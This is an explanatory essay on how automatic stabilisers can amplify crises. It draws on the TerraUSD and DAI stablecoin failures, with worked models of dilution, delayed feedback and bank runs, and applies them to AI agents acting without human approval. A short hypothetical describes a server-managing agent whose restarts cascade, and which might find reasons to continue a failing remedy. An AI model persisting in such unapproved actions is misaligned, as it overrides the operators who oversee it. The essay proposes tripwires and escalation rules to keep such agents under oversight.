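# When automatic stabilisers amplify a crisis: evidence from stablecoin collapses for AI agents that act alone

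## Automatic stabilisers, feedback and stablecoins

An automatic stabiliser is a rule, run by software or contract, that acts without human approval to return some quantity to its target. Household thermostats and cruise control in cars are familiar mechanical examples. Under enough stress, some stabilisers keep making corrections that enlarge the problem. Unusually well recorded cases come from algorithmic stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose price depends mainly on rules that create and destroy tokens. The largest of them, TerraUSD, fell from one dollar to about ten cents within days in May 2022. These cases are relevant to the builders of AI agents, who must now decide how much an agent may do in an emergency before a person has approved it.

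### Feedback and its two directions

In engineering, feedback means that two systems influence each other. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes a modern controller as a loop of sensing, computing and acting. A thermostat is a simple example. Its sensor measures a room temperature of, say, 18°C. The controller compares that with a target of 20°C and turns on the heating. When the room reaches 20°C, the heating goes off. This is correcting feedback, in which the response shrinks the deviation that triggered it.

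Delay complicates even temperature control. A radiator takes time to warm up and stays hot after the boiler stops, and the sensor lags behind the air around it. If the heating ran until the sensor read 20°C, the room would overshoot. As Åström and Murray point out, a good thermostat therefore cuts the heating slightly before the room reaches its target. Simple on-off control also tends to make the temperature swing, because it applies the maximum correction however small the error.

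The action also has a limit. On a cold enough night the boiler runs flat out and the room goes on cooling. Åström and Murray describe the feedback loop as broken at that point, because the boiler stays at its maximum whatever the sensor reads. Their example is a car on cruise control that meets a six-degree hill. The controller keeps a running total of past errors, which normally lets it remove a persistent shortfall in speed. Once the throttle is wide open, the total keeps growing but cannot open it any further. The car regains its set speed about 25 seconds after it meets the hill, but the accumulated total keeps the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots and takes roughly another 15 seconds to settle. The remedy is to feed the throttle's actual position back to the controller, so that it stops accumulating demands the engine cannot meet. This prevents the overshoot but does not give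 the engine more power. *Integrator Anti-windup*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, makes the same point about actuators in general.

In amplifying feedback, by contrast, the response enlarges the deviation that triggered it. The usual example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks it up again, so the howl grows until the equipment can go no louder. Engineers call correcting feedback "negative" and amplifying feedback "positive", but these words cause confusion outside engineering. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023), a study of the TerraUSD collapse, uses "negative feedback" for the harmful, amplifying kind. The terms "correcting" and "amplifying" avoid this confusion.

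When people are part of a feedback loop, their beliefs are part of it too. The investor George Soros calls such a loop reflexive. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) describes how people act on imperfect views of a situation and so change it, and how the changed situation then affects their views. For example, if enough depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

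### Three ways to hold a token at a dollar

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to trade at a fixed price, its peg, which is usually one US dollar. It exists on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that can also run small programs, called contracts. Most cryptocurrencies swing too much in price to serve as money, so stablecoins are used instead. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) reports that more than three quarters of all crypto trading in June 2022 involved a stablecoin. *Stablecoins* (Mahrous, Caprolu and Di Pietro, 2025) puts the total value of all stablecoins above $200 billion in January 2025.

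The nearest precedent for a stablecoin is a central bank's defence of an exchange rate. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (Pongmala, Qin and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a currency slips, the central bank spends foreign reserves to buy it back. A stablecoin likewise needs backing, in the form of assets or token value, which designers supply in three main ways.

The simplest stabiliser is a reserve of outside assets. A company such as Tether or Circle holds cash and short-term debt and issues tokens against them. If the token trades at $1.01, a trader can give the company a dollar, receive a token and sell it at a profit, and the extra supply brings the price down. If it trades at $0.99, the trader can buy it and return it to the company for a dollar. These outside assets keep their value if the stablecoin fails. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj (2023), in *What Keeps Stablecoins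 Stable?*, argue that traders' access to the issuer is a key factor in how well a peg holds. The company must also hold the reserves it claims. An American regulator fined Tether for misleading statements about its reserves, though Pongmala and colleagues note that its token stayed around a dollar.

A second design uses over-collateralised loans. To borrow one DAI, the best-known coin of this type, a user locks up about $1.50 worth of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Repaying the DAI releases the Ether. If the Ether falls so far in value that the loan looks unsafe, the contract lets anyone repay the loan and take the collateral. When DAI trades below a dollar, borrowers can buy it to clear a dollar of debt for less than a dollar, which raises its price. But users must lock up more than they borrow, which limits how large such a coin can grow.

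Algorithmic stablecoins do without most or all of this outside backing. The protocol, the set of contracts that governs the coin, promises to swap one stablecoin for a dollar's worth of newly created partner tokens, and to make the opposite swap on the same terms. For TerraUSD, or UST, the partner token was LUNA. This arrangement ties up no capital and can grow as fast as demand for the coin. But LUNA depended on the same network as UST, since its value came from a share of the network's transaction fees, a vote on the network's future, and a great deal of speculation. If people lost faith in the network, UST and its backing would lose value together.

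Pongmala and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of these designs. In their model, a fully reserved dollar coin has a single equilibrium, at the peg, whatever the state of the economy. An algorithmic coin also has a single equilibrium at the peg when conditions are good, but when conditions are poor, every equilibrium lies off the peg, even though the redemption rule stays the same. Investors seem to have drawn a similar lesson from TerraUSD, whose failure undermined the credibility of algorithmic stablecoins as a class, according to *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026).

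### One redemption, with numbers

Suppose that UST has slipped to $0.98 and that LUNA trades at $80, roughly its price just before the collapse. A trader buys one million UST on an exchange for $980,000 and sends them to Terra's swap contract, which destroys them. The contract values each UST at one dollar, whatever the market price, and withholds a 0.5% fee called the spread. It then creates $995,000 worth of LUNA, which at $80 comes to 12,437.5 tokens. The trader sells these on an exchange and makes $15,000, less the exchange's own charges. The purchase has pushed the price of UST up a little, and the swap has cut the supply by one million. If enough traders do the same, the price rises until it is below a dollar by no more than about the size of the fee. When UST trades above a dollar, traders instead buy LUNA, swap it for new UST and sell the UST at a premium.

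Unlike a thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches on the boiler, the contract never measures the price of UST. People and trading bots monitor the price and make the trades that correct it. They trade only when they can profit from the gap between the price and the peg, and none of them is obliged to trade.

The contract does need the price of LUNA, which outside exchanges set. It gets this from an oracle, a service that feeds outside prices to a blockchain contract. On Terra, the validators (the operators who confirm transactions) each submitted a price, and the median became the official one, as Kurovskiy and Rostova describe. According to Liu and colleagues, the official price was updated every 30 seconds. That delay matters little on a quiet day, but suppose LUNA has dropped to $76 on the exchanges while the oracle still reads $80. The contract creates the same 12,437.5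 tokens, but they now sell for $945,250, so the trader loses $34,750 instead of gaining $15,000. Even with a perfect oracle, a fall of just over 1.5% between redemption and sale would wipe out the gain. Traders could not avoid that wait, because the contract paid out only in LUNA, never in dollars or in any asset from outside the Terra system.

An oracle can also be manipulated. An attacker could sell LUNA on the exchanges to depress its price, swap UST for an inflated quantity of LUNA, bid the price up again and swap back into more UST than before. To deter this, Terra used a spread that rose once the day's swaps passed a set volume, which Liu and colleagues record as $293 million from February 2022. This is a soft form of rate limit, a ceiling on how much a controller may do in a given time. It protects the oracle but also weakens the correction when many holders want to redeem at once.

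The redemption above adds 12,437.5 LUNA to the supply at a price of $80 and would add 124,375 at $8. Traders sell the new tokens, which lowers the price, so the next redemption has to create more of them. This has little effect while the stock of UST is small relative to LUNA's market value. Liu and colleagues therefore include limited damage to LUNA's price among three conditions for the peg to work: the oracle must be accurate, traders must have a reason to defend the peg, and conversions must not lower LUNA's price much. When the third condition fails, the system has passed its reversal point, beyond which the same rule amplifies deviations from the peg instead of correcting them. Redemptions reduce the value of the backing, which drives further redemptions, in a collapse known as a death spiral. The spiral is reflexive, since anyone who expects it does best to sell LUNA before it begins.

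### Why these collapses serve as a model

TerraUSD was the largest such failure, but others came before it, including IRON in 2021 and Basis Cash. These failures are useful even to readers with no interest in cryptocurrency, because few bank runs have left comparable evidence. Soros thought financial markets were a good laboratory for reflexivity because so many of the facts are numbers and the records survive. Blockchains are considerably better for this purpose because they can make both a system's rules and its actions public. Anybody could read Terra's rules and work out beforehand how the swap contract would respond to a given price and volume. Liu and colleagues assembled 228 million transactions from October 2020 to mid-May 2022. These were stored in 7.5 million batches, called blocks, with a new one about every seven seconds. For each token transfer, they could recover the time, sender,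 recipient, token and amount. Their data also include 367 million oracle price votes, so researchers can check both what price the controller was using and what it did.

The blockchain record has gaps. Addresses are pseudonyms, and trades inside a conventional exchange such as Binance do not appear on it, so researchers have had to match it against the exchanges' own data. Anyone could read the record during the run, and Liu and colleagues conclude that investors used it to watch one another, which made the run faster.

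Terra's controller followed its published instructions until the collapse was well advanced. *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic*, a 2022 paper on the aftermath, describes the algorithm creating trillions of LUNA "as designed". People changed the rules only towards the end, when Terra removed the limit on redemptions on 12 May 2022 and the validators halted the blockchain the next day. Because the software had done what it was instructed to do until then, the case can be used to examine whether those instructions were safe to follow under that much stress.

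### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that plans and carries out actions, such as running commands, changing settings or moving money, without a person approving each step. An agent might look after a company's servers at night. If errors begin to climb, it can restart machines within seconds, while the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem. If the agent waits, the fault may spread. If it acts, each restart shifts work onto the remaining machines, which may then fail too, leading the agent to restart those as well. Its designers therefore have to decide what it should be allowed to do alone when a human would be too slow.

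Applying the stablecoin evidence to that question is an argument by analogy. The imagined agent and Terra's swap contract both act faster than anyone can approve, and both act on a system that their own actions change. The most obvious difference is that the contract applied one fixed formula, whereas an agent might notice that its remedy was failing and stop, or might find reasons to continue. Soros asked whether a computerised trading program counts as a thinking participant, but answered only that human language, emotions and culture make for a far richer view of the world. The stablecoin collapses show that a contract can follow its rule exactly and still deepen a crisis. Only evidence about AI agents can show whether they fail in the same way, and how often.

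A tripwire is a measured condition, fixed in advance, that changes or stops what an automated controller may do. For the server agent, it might be more than a tenth of the machines restarting within ten minutes, after which the agent may keep monitoring the system but may not restart anything. An escalation rule specifies who must decide once a tripwire is crossed, how fast, and what happens if nobody answers. The agent might page the engineer, then a manager after five minutes, and return the system to its last working settings if nobody answers within fifteen minutes. That last instruction is easy to leave out, but it may matter most at night, when people are less likely to answer. A tripwire is also an automatic rule with its own sensor and delay, so it can fire too late or on a bad reading.

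## The theory of when a correcting rule makes a crisis worse

A redemption rule can correct a crisis or amplify it, depending on how much holders redeem relative to the value of the backing, how buyers of the partner token react, how old the controller's readings are, and what holders expect each other to do.

### Dilution

Suppose that the market puts a total value of V dollars on a partner token, and that this total stays the same however many tokens exist. With L tokens in circulation, each is worth V/L. Holders then redeem r dollars' worth of stablecoins in one batch, and the protocol pays them with n new tokens. Each token is now worth V/(L + n), and the new ones must be worth r between them:

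n × V/(L + n) = r, so n = rL/(V − r)

If V is $10 billion and L is one billion, a token starts at $10.

| Redeemed | New tokens | Price of a token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.11 billion | $9.00 |
| $5 billion | 1 billion | $5.00 |
| $9 billion | 9 billion | $1.00 |
| $9.9 billion | 99 billion | $0.10 |

Redeeming the full $10 billion is impossible, because the original billion tokens would have to be worth nothing. If V is the tokens' total value before redemption and L is their original number, the price after redeeming r dollars is (V − r)/L, so every dollar redeemed costs the existing holders one dollar. The token count rises sharply only because each new token is worth so little by then.

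A real contract pays out at the latest oracle price instead of solving this equation. If $5 billion of redemptions arrived together while the oracle price was $10, the contract would create 500 million tokens, the price would settle at $6.67, and the redeemers would hold $3.33 billion, or 67 cents on the dollar. If the redemptions came one after another, with each redeemer selling at once to a new buyer, the supply would grow only by a factor of e^(r/V). For $9.9 billion of redemptions, that factor is about 2.7, compared with 100 under the equation. The redeemers then get their full dollar, and the loss falls on the old holders and on the new buyers, who pay the current price for a token that the next redemption will dilute.

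This way of paying for redemptions predates Terra. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2019) describes Steem Dollars, which holders could redeem for a dollar's worth of newly created Steem, so all Steem holders paid for each redemption through inflation. V can also change. *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) reports that LUNA's supply grew by a factor of 19,000, far more than redemptions at a constant V could explain.

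### The reversal point

Call the partner token's total market value M and the value of the outstanding stablecoins U. The margin M − U is a rough measure of whether the backing could cover every coin. A redemption of r dollars removes r from U. Selling the new tokens also changes M, so let k be the number of dollars by which M falls for each dollar redeemed and sold. The new margin is

(M − kr) − (U − r) = (M − U) + (1 − k)r

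The rule corrects while k is below 1, because each redemption widens the margin, but it amplifies the crisis once k is above 1, because each redemption then narrows the margin.

Suppose M is $12 billion, U is $10 billion, and holders redeem $2 billion. If k is 0.5, M falls to $11 billion and U to $8 billion, so the margin grows from $2 billion to $3 billion. If k is 3, M falls to $6 billion and U to $8 billion, so the coins exceed their backing by $2 billion. A second redemption of the same size, at the same k, would make the partner token worthless and leave $6 billion of coins in circulation.

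Selling $2 billion of tokens can remove $6 billion of market value because market value is the latest sale price multiplied by all the tokens in existence. A sale into a thin market lowers that price, which also reduces the value of the tokens that nobody has sold. The dilution example kept total value constant, so k was zero. In practice k rises as buyers step back, and the redemption rule does not adjust for it. Even when k is above 1, a spiral also requires the thinner margin to lead more people to redeem.

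*Money Creation in Decentralized Finance*, by Ye Li and Simon Mayer, models a similar margin, the issuer's reserves minus the value of its outstanding coins. When the margin is large, the coin stays at its peg, demand and revenue are high, and the margin grows further. When it is too thin, the issuer can fall into what they call an "instability trap".

Liu and colleagues object to the idea that redemptions must hurt the partner token. UST was in effect convertible debt, a claim on LUNA's value that its holder could turn into LUNA. Fully rational investors would have accounted for that claim before anyone exercised it. Suppose the whole network is worth $22 billion and stablecoin holders have a claim on $10 billion of it, which leaves $12 billion for the partner token. When holders convert $2 billion, their remaining claim falls to $8 billion and the partner token's total value rises to $14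 billion. The number of tokens rises in proportion, so the price of each stays the same. Here k is −1, and the margin improves by two dollars for every dollar redeemed.

The objection holds only if the network is worth enough to cover the claim, as Liu and colleagues say, and token holders have done this calculation in advance. If they have not, the first large redemptions force them to do it. Those who do it first gain by selling before the others, and the price can fall by much more than the day's redemptions would justify. Redemptions may also reflect news that nobody could have priced in. If people are redeeming because they no longer want to use the network, then $22 billion was too high to begin with.

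A token can collapse even when traders price it rationally. In Uhlig's model, traders know how fast holders will redeem but not how long the run will last. Each hour there is some chance that the run stops and the token's market value returns to normal. Let α be the total redemptions that traders expect, as a share of that normal market value. By the time redemptions start, traders have marked the token down to about (1 − α) of its old price, which is the dilution formula with α in place of r/V. In Uhlig's numerical example, α is 0.5 and traders have 50 hours' notice, so a $100 token falls to about $50 before anyone redeems a coin, then keeps falling for as long as the run continues.

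The probability that the run ends in a suspension of redemptions also depends on the share α. At an α of 0.5 it is about 0.004, or one in 250. (Uhlig's text prints "0.004 percent", but the equations give 0.4 percent.) With the other settings unchanged, it is less than one in a hundred million at an α of 0.2 and about one in 25 at 0.8. These figures probably understate the risk, because this part of the model fixes the pace of redemptions in advance. It therefore leaves out the most important feedback loop, in which a falling token price frightens more holders into redeeming.

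### Small and large shocks

A partner token needs some source of value. In *Can Stablecoins be Stable?*, d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer (2022) take this source to be seigniorage, the income that an issuer earns because people accept a lower return on money than on other assets. In their model, demand for the coin drifts up and down and occasionally drops suddenly. When demand drops, the platform has to buy back coins to hold the peg, and it pays for them by selling new partner tokens.

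The value of such a platform scales with demand, so the earlier figures show how large a shock it can survive. Partner tokens are worth $12 billion and there are $10 billion of coins. If demand halves, the platform must buy back $5 billion of coins. Its tokens are then worth $6 billion, so it can raise the money and hold the peg, and the old token holders keep the remaining $1 billion. If demand falls by 60%, the platform must buy back $6 billion of coins, but all its tokens would be worth only $4.8 billion, so even handing the entire platform to new investors would not raise enough. The largest fall in demand the platform can survive is 12/22, or about 55%.

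Beyond that limit, the partner token is worth nothing, and the coin trades below a dollar, keeping some value because holders hope demand will recover. In this model, the platform loses the peg after a large shock even though everyone is rational and the platform can fully commit to its rules.

The example also shows why k is hard to measure. The halving of demand caused both the partner token's $6 billion loss of market value and the platform's $5 billion of coin buybacks, so the ratio between them, 1.2, is not a reliable estimate of k. Anyone who estimates k from market records has to separate the effect of redemptions on the token's value from the effect of whatever drove people to redeem.

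Two further results limit what an algorithmic design can achieve. A platform without outside backing has value only if demand for its coin keeps growing, which d'Avernas and colleagues connect to the common charge that such coins are Ponzi schemes. Even with perfect commitment, there is an equilibrium in which both the coin and the token are worthless, like banknotes that no shop accepts. Full reserves always hold the peg in this model, as they do in the model by Pongmala and colleagues, but the platform's owners must then hold assets that earn less than they could get elsewhere. The journal version, *Can Stablecoins Be Stable?* (2026), adds that an issuer free to change its mind cannot credibly promise to buy back coins when demand drops, even with full reserves. Immutable contracts therefore help in this model, but they also prevent anyone from stopping a rule that has passed its reversal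 point.

### Acting on an old reading

A controller can create an amplifying loop with no fragile token and no frightened crowd, simply by reacting too strongly to old information. Let x be the deviation from target at each time step, K the strength of the correction, and d the age of the reading in steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d)

With a fresh reading, d is zero and each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − K. The deviation shrinks for any K between 0 and 2. At K = 1.5 the controller overshoots, but by less each time.

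Suppose the server agent is ten machines short and works from a reading one step old. It orders as many machines as the reading shows missing, so K is 1. Ten machines arrive, but the next reading was taken before they did, so the agent orders ten more. There are now ten too many, and the agent makes the same mistake when it removes them.

| Deviation at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
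| No delay, K = 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| One step of delay, K = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| One step of delay, K = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| One step of delay, K = 1.5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 |

A correction strength of 1.5 settles the system when the reading is fresh and wrecks it when the reading is one step old.

To find the limit for any delay, try solutions of the form x(t) = z^t. Substitution gives z^(d+1) − z^d + K = 0. Deviations die away if every root z has a size below 1, so the limit lies where a root first reaches size 1 and the system oscillates for ever. Such a root has the form z = e^(iθ). For K = z^d(1 − z) to be a positive real number, the smallest possible θ is π/(2d+1), and the size of 1 − z is then 2 sin(θ/2). The correction is therefore stable only if

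0 < K < 2 sin(π/(2(2d+1)))

The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay, 0.62 with two steps and about 0.28 with five. Longer delays also make the swings slower. At the limit, a full cycle takes six steps with a one-step delay and 22 steps with a five-step delay, so an operator who watches only the first few steps might think the correction is working.

Delay here is measured in controller steps rather than seconds. A controller that acts every 30 seconds on readings 30 seconds old has a delay of one step, and a K of 0.5 is safe. If it acts every six seconds on readings that are still 30 seconds old, the delay becomes five steps, and a K of 0.5 is well past the limit. A controller that acts more often therefore needs either fresher readings or a smaller K.

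The formula does not apply directly to Terra, where traders decided how strongly to respond and several quantities changed at once. But it shows that acting fast, which people often consider an automatic controller's main advantage, is safe only if the controller's sensors are proportionally fast.

### Why leaving can be rational

The traders and holders in a stablecoin system also respond to one another. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, study speculators who decide whether to sell a pegged currency. Defending the peg costs the government more when many people sell and less when the economy is strong. If the economy is weak enough, the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. If it is strong enough, even a successful attack would not repay its cost. Between these extremes the currency is "ripe for attack", and the peg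 holds unless enough people sell. When everyone knows the exact state of the economy, and knows that the others know it, the theory allows either outcome in this middle range and cannot predict which will occur.

Morris and Shin resolve this by giving each speculator private, slightly inaccurate information about the economy. That leaves a single threshold of economic strength, below which an attack always succeeds and above which the government keeps the peg.

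A simplified version for a stablecoin shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that the peg fails if at least a share s of holders leave, and that s is higher in a sounder system. Leaving costs 5 cents a coin. Staying costs 50 cents if the peg fails and nothing if it holds. Each holder has a slightly noisy reading of s. A holder whose reading is exactly at the threshold between leaving and staying cannot tell whether other people's readings are mostly higher or lower, so to that holder every share of leavers from none to all is equally likely. The chance of failure is then 1 − s, and leaving is worthwhile if 50 × (1 − s) > 5, or s < 0.9. Holders will therefore run on a system that could have survived 85% of them leaving. If leaving costs 20 cents, the threshold drops to 0.6.

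Higher exit costs make runs less likely in this model, as higher transaction costs do in Morris and Shin's. For an algorithmic stablecoin, however, the spread that discourages a run also discourages the arbitrage that maintains the peg on ordinary days.

Unlike a private signal, a price on a screen is visible to every holder, and every holder knows that the others can see it too. A fall to 98 cents may be weak evidence about the backing but strong evidence about what other holders are now considering. A holder who thinks the backing is sound may still leave, because the others have seen the same price and could leave first. In Morris and Shin's account, how public the information is matters more than how much of it there is. By the same logic, a credible public reassurance can persuade holders to stay. Liu and colleagues point out that large withdrawals on a blockchain are also public signals.

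*Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, by Goldstein and Pauzner, models the extra advantage that bank deposits give to people who withdraw early. Suppose 100 depositors each put in one unit, and the bank pays 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early. Its investments fetch one unit each if it sells them early and two if it waits. If 50 people withdraw, the bank sells 62.5 units, and the remaining 37.5 grow to 75, or 1.5 for each person who waited. If 60 withdraw, those who wait get 1.25, the same as those who left. If 70 withdraw, they get 0.83. A depositor who expects more than 60 withdrawals therefore does better to withdraw too, even though the investments are good.

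In the full model the investments may also fail, and depositors have slightly different estimates of that risk. A run happens whenever the outlook drops below a critical level. Many of these runs are still panics, because the depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to stay. The more the bank promises to early leavers, the more likely a run becomes. An algorithmic stablecoin's promise is generous, since holders can redeem each coin on demand for a full dollar's worth of the partner token, however weak that token has become.

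### When forced buying pushes the price up

*While Stability Lasts* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2020) models an amplifying loop in which a stablecoin rises above its peg even as its backing drains away, whereas in a death spiral the coin falls below its peg. The loop affects over-collateralised coins such as DAI. When the Ether backing a loan falls too far in value, a forced liquidation uses some of it to buy back coins and cancel debt. This is meant to make the remaining loan safer, but it also makes the coin scarcer, so its price rises and the next buyback costs more.

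The model has one speculator, who issues the coins, and a group of buyers who want to hold a fixed dollar amount of them. Each coin's price is that amount divided by the number of coins. Suppose buyers want $100 worth, and 100 coins exist against $150 of Ether, the minimum ratio of 1.5. Ether then falls by 5%, to $142.50. The liquidation rule requires buying back 15 coins, which would restore the ratio if each cost a dollar. But with 85 coins left, the price rises to $1.18, so the purchase costs $17.65. The ratio improves from 1.43 to 1.47, and further, smaller rounds of buying close most of the remaining gap.

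If Ether falls by 10% instead, the contract has to buy back 30 coins at $1.43 each. That leaves $92 of Ether behind 70 coins, so the purchase lowers the ratio from 1.35 to 1.32. A second round of purchases leaves about $34 behind 44 coins, even though Ether has not fallen any further.

Buying back a coin improves the ratio only if the coin costs less than the collateral behind it. In this example, one liquidation starts to do harm once Ether has fallen about 9%. Klages-Mundt and Minca argue more generally that small liquidations reduce the speculator's leverage, meaning debt relative to collateral, but very large ones may not because of their effect on the coin's price.

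The example is harsher than most real markets, because its buyers keep the same number of dollars in the coin even at a steep premium. Klages-Mundt and Minca defend this as a short-run assumption, since other applications lock up many of the coins and a congested blockchain can delay the trades that would bring the price down. Their 2019 paper described this kind of spiral before DAI went through one in March 2020.

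They also prove that the system behaves differently in two regions. In the stable region, the number of coins tends to grow and the price stays close to the peg. Suppose Ether has an expected return of 50% a year and a 0.1% chance per period of a fall large enough to consume all the collateral. The probability that the coin strays more than 10 cents from its peg before the system leaves this region is then at most 4.2%. The system leaves when the expected price starts to rise or when the actual price passes a set ceiling.

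In the unstable region, the speculator is expected to shrink the stablecoin supply, so the price tends to climb. If two systems differ only in collateral, the price varies more in the one with less. A sudden loss of collateral can push the system into this region. Gloomier expectations about Ether or the cost of future liquidations can do the same, even before any liquidation takes place. Klages-Mundt and Minca suggest that users could monitor the region's boundaries for warning that the system's behaviour has changed.

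In Klages-Mundt and Minca's model, the spiral disappears if buyers always absorb price differences, or if an unlimited number of new speculators will issue coins whenever the price rises. Both remedies stop working once people expect Ether to fall, because nobody then wants to borrow against it. They conclude that only assets whose value does not move with Ether can fully remove the danger, but those assets currently depend on the kind of central custodian that such coins exist to avoid. In a related result, *A Theoretical Approach to Stablecoin Design via Price Windows*, by Molinet and Filos-Ratsikas, finds that a backed coin that anybody can create and redeem at constant prices needs either reserves that are already stable or a second stabilising mechanism to be stable in both the short and the long run.

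## The collapse of TerraUSD reconstructed from transaction records

Liu and colleagues used transaction records to reconstruct most of what people did during the run on TerraUSD. Actions are easier to recover than what holders expect of one another or how far the next sale will move the price, which nobody can directly observe during a run.

The researchers ran their own copy of the Terra software and read the log of every transaction. The 228 million transactions had produced 657 million log entries, including 109 million transfers of LUNA or UST and 1.8 million records of swap contract activity. They worked out what each address held on a given day by taking a complete snapshot of the blockchain from its upgrade in September 2021 and applying every later transfer. A data company supplied trades and minute-by-minute order books from 19 exchanges. An order book lists unfilled offers to buy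 and sell, so it shows how large a sale the market could absorb. They also tracked UST on Ethereum, where it had its deepest market.

Names for some of the 3.7 million addresses came from analytics firms, online forums and published code. Other addresses were recognisable from patterns in their transactions, such as the account numbers that exchanges ask customers to attach to each deposit.

The method cannot reliably link transactions to people, because one person can control several addresses and the exchanges' data do not identify traders. Because transactions also do not show motive and the collapse happened only once, Liu and colleagues do not claim that the run was inevitable. They judge it unlikely that a single attacker caused it, because many large holders left within hours of each other. A later paper by Joshi follows the run across the major exchanges to find when arbitrage stopped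 working.

### How the swap contract set its fee

Terra's *Market*, the technical documentation for the swap contract, explains how the spread rose from its minimum of 0.5% when many people redeemed at once. The contract kept two pools that existed only as numbers, one of stablecoins and one of LUNA. Both started at a base size B, measured in SDRs (the International Monetary Fund's currency unit, worth about $1.35 in May 2022). A number, δ, recorded how far recent redemptions had pushed the pools out of balance.

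Redeeming x SDR worth of stablecoins added x to δ. The stablecoin pool was then B + δ and the LUNA pool was B²/(B + δ), so their product was always B². In the documentation's example, both pools start at 1,000 SDR. Someone who swaps in 100 SDR of stablecoins gets 90.91 SDR worth of LUNA, a spread of about 9%. The next person to make the same swap gets worse terms.

For a very small redemption, the payout per SDR is B²/(B + δ)². If s is the spread on that redemption, then

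1 − s = B²/(B + δ)², so δ = B(1/√(1 − s) − 1)

At the end of every block, the contract reduced δ by a fraction 1/R, where R is the recovery period in blocks. Under steady redemptions, δ settles where this reduction equals the amount that redemptions add per block. With 14,400 blocks a day, the daily redemption volume is then 14,400·δ/R.

When the run began, B was 50 million SDR and R was 36 blocks. The figures below are calculated from those settings and the formulas above. Neither Terra nor Liu and colleagues published them.

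| Spread on the next redemption | δ, million SDR | Redemptions per day, SDR |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 billion |
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.1 billion |
| 20% | 5.9 | 2.4 billion |
| 40% | 14.5 | 5.8 billion |

The first row comes to about $275 million a day, close to the $293 million that Terra quoted as its daily limit. The "limit" therefore seems to have been the volume at which the spread reached about 2%. (The calculation assumes a block every six seconds. At the average of seven seconds that *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* gives, each volume would be about 14% lower.)

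The formula makes each redemption more expensive but never blocks one. The documentation presents this as an advantage because the contract could handle swaps of any size. Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, had already shown that the higher fees did little to prevent large swaps. In November 2021 its founder, Do Kwon, won votes to convert 88.7 million LUNA from a community fund into UST. The conversion took a few days, far exceeded the daily limit at the time and cost about 30% in fees.

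Charging a spread does little to slow redemptions in a run, because redeemers compare the spread with the discount on UST. A 2% spread wipes out the gain from buying UST at 98 cents and redeeming it, but at 60 cents a redeemer breaks even at a spread of 40%. So as the peg weakened, the contract let through more redemptions, up to 29 times as many a day at a 40% discount as at 2%. Liu and colleagues found that the discount, the spread and the volume of swaps moved closely together during the run.

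The formula also left out earlier redemptions and LUNA's market value. With R at 36 blocks, about two thirds of any deviation faded within four minutes, so the spread reflected only the last few minutes of redemptions, however many billions had come before. The designers wanted the fee to spike in a brief shock and to fall again if the change in demand was lasting. A given flow of redemptions also produced the same spread whether LUNA stood at $80 or at two cents. The contract therefore could not detect that it was near its reversal point.

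The spread applied only to the swap contract. Staking Rewards' *Terra*, an industry commentary, calls it an exit tax and points out that UST holders on outside exchanges could sell there without paying it. These sales still affected the contract indirectly, because they widened the discount and drew in arbitrageurs.

### Where 18.5 billion UST came from

Most UST existed because of Anchor, a lending service on the Terra blockchain that paid depositors about 19.5% a year. Comparable services on Ethereum paid 2 to 3% on other stablecoins in early 2022.

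A lender normally pays its depositors from the interest its borrowers pay. Anchor charged borrowers 2%, plus 42% multiplied by the share of deposits on loan. If half the deposits were on loan, borrowers would pay 23%, or 11.5% spread across all deposits. Anchor also collected rewards on the tokens borrowers put up as collateral, but it gave borrowers so many of its own tokens that borrowing always cost less overall than depositing earned. Many users took advantage of this, and between 20% and 60% of loans went straight back into Anchor as deposits.

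A reserve covered the shortfall. Terraform and its affiliated foundation topped it up with $71 million in July 2021 and 510 million UST in February 2022, both obtained by swapping LUNA for new UST. The stabiliser thus funded the interest that attracted depositors, whose UST it would later have to redeem. By April 2022 the subsidy cost $6 million a day.

The supply of UST rose from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion with the November 2021 conversion and reached 18.5 billion by May 2022. About 12 billion of it was in Anchor. Ordinary traders had no reason to create more UST from late 2021, because it rarely traded more than half a cent above a dollar, while the fee for creating it was around 1%. Liu and colleagues traced 90% of the swaps from LUNA into UST to 26 addresses, nearly all of which Terraform controlled. The size of the system had therefore depended more on Terraform's decisions than on the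 correcting rule.

Anchor's deposits were also concentrated. Of about 160,000 depositor addresses, 109 held more than 10 million UST each and about 5 billion UST in total. A small number of depositors could therefore move a large part of the deposits.

Anchor's users voted on its interest rate with a separate token. Holders of this token earned more as deposits grew, so they gained from a high rate, while holders of LUNA bore most of the risk. Even so, in March 2022 they approved a gradual cut of at most 1.5 percentage points a month, starting on 1 May. By then depositors had been leaving faster and arriving more slowly for several weeks.

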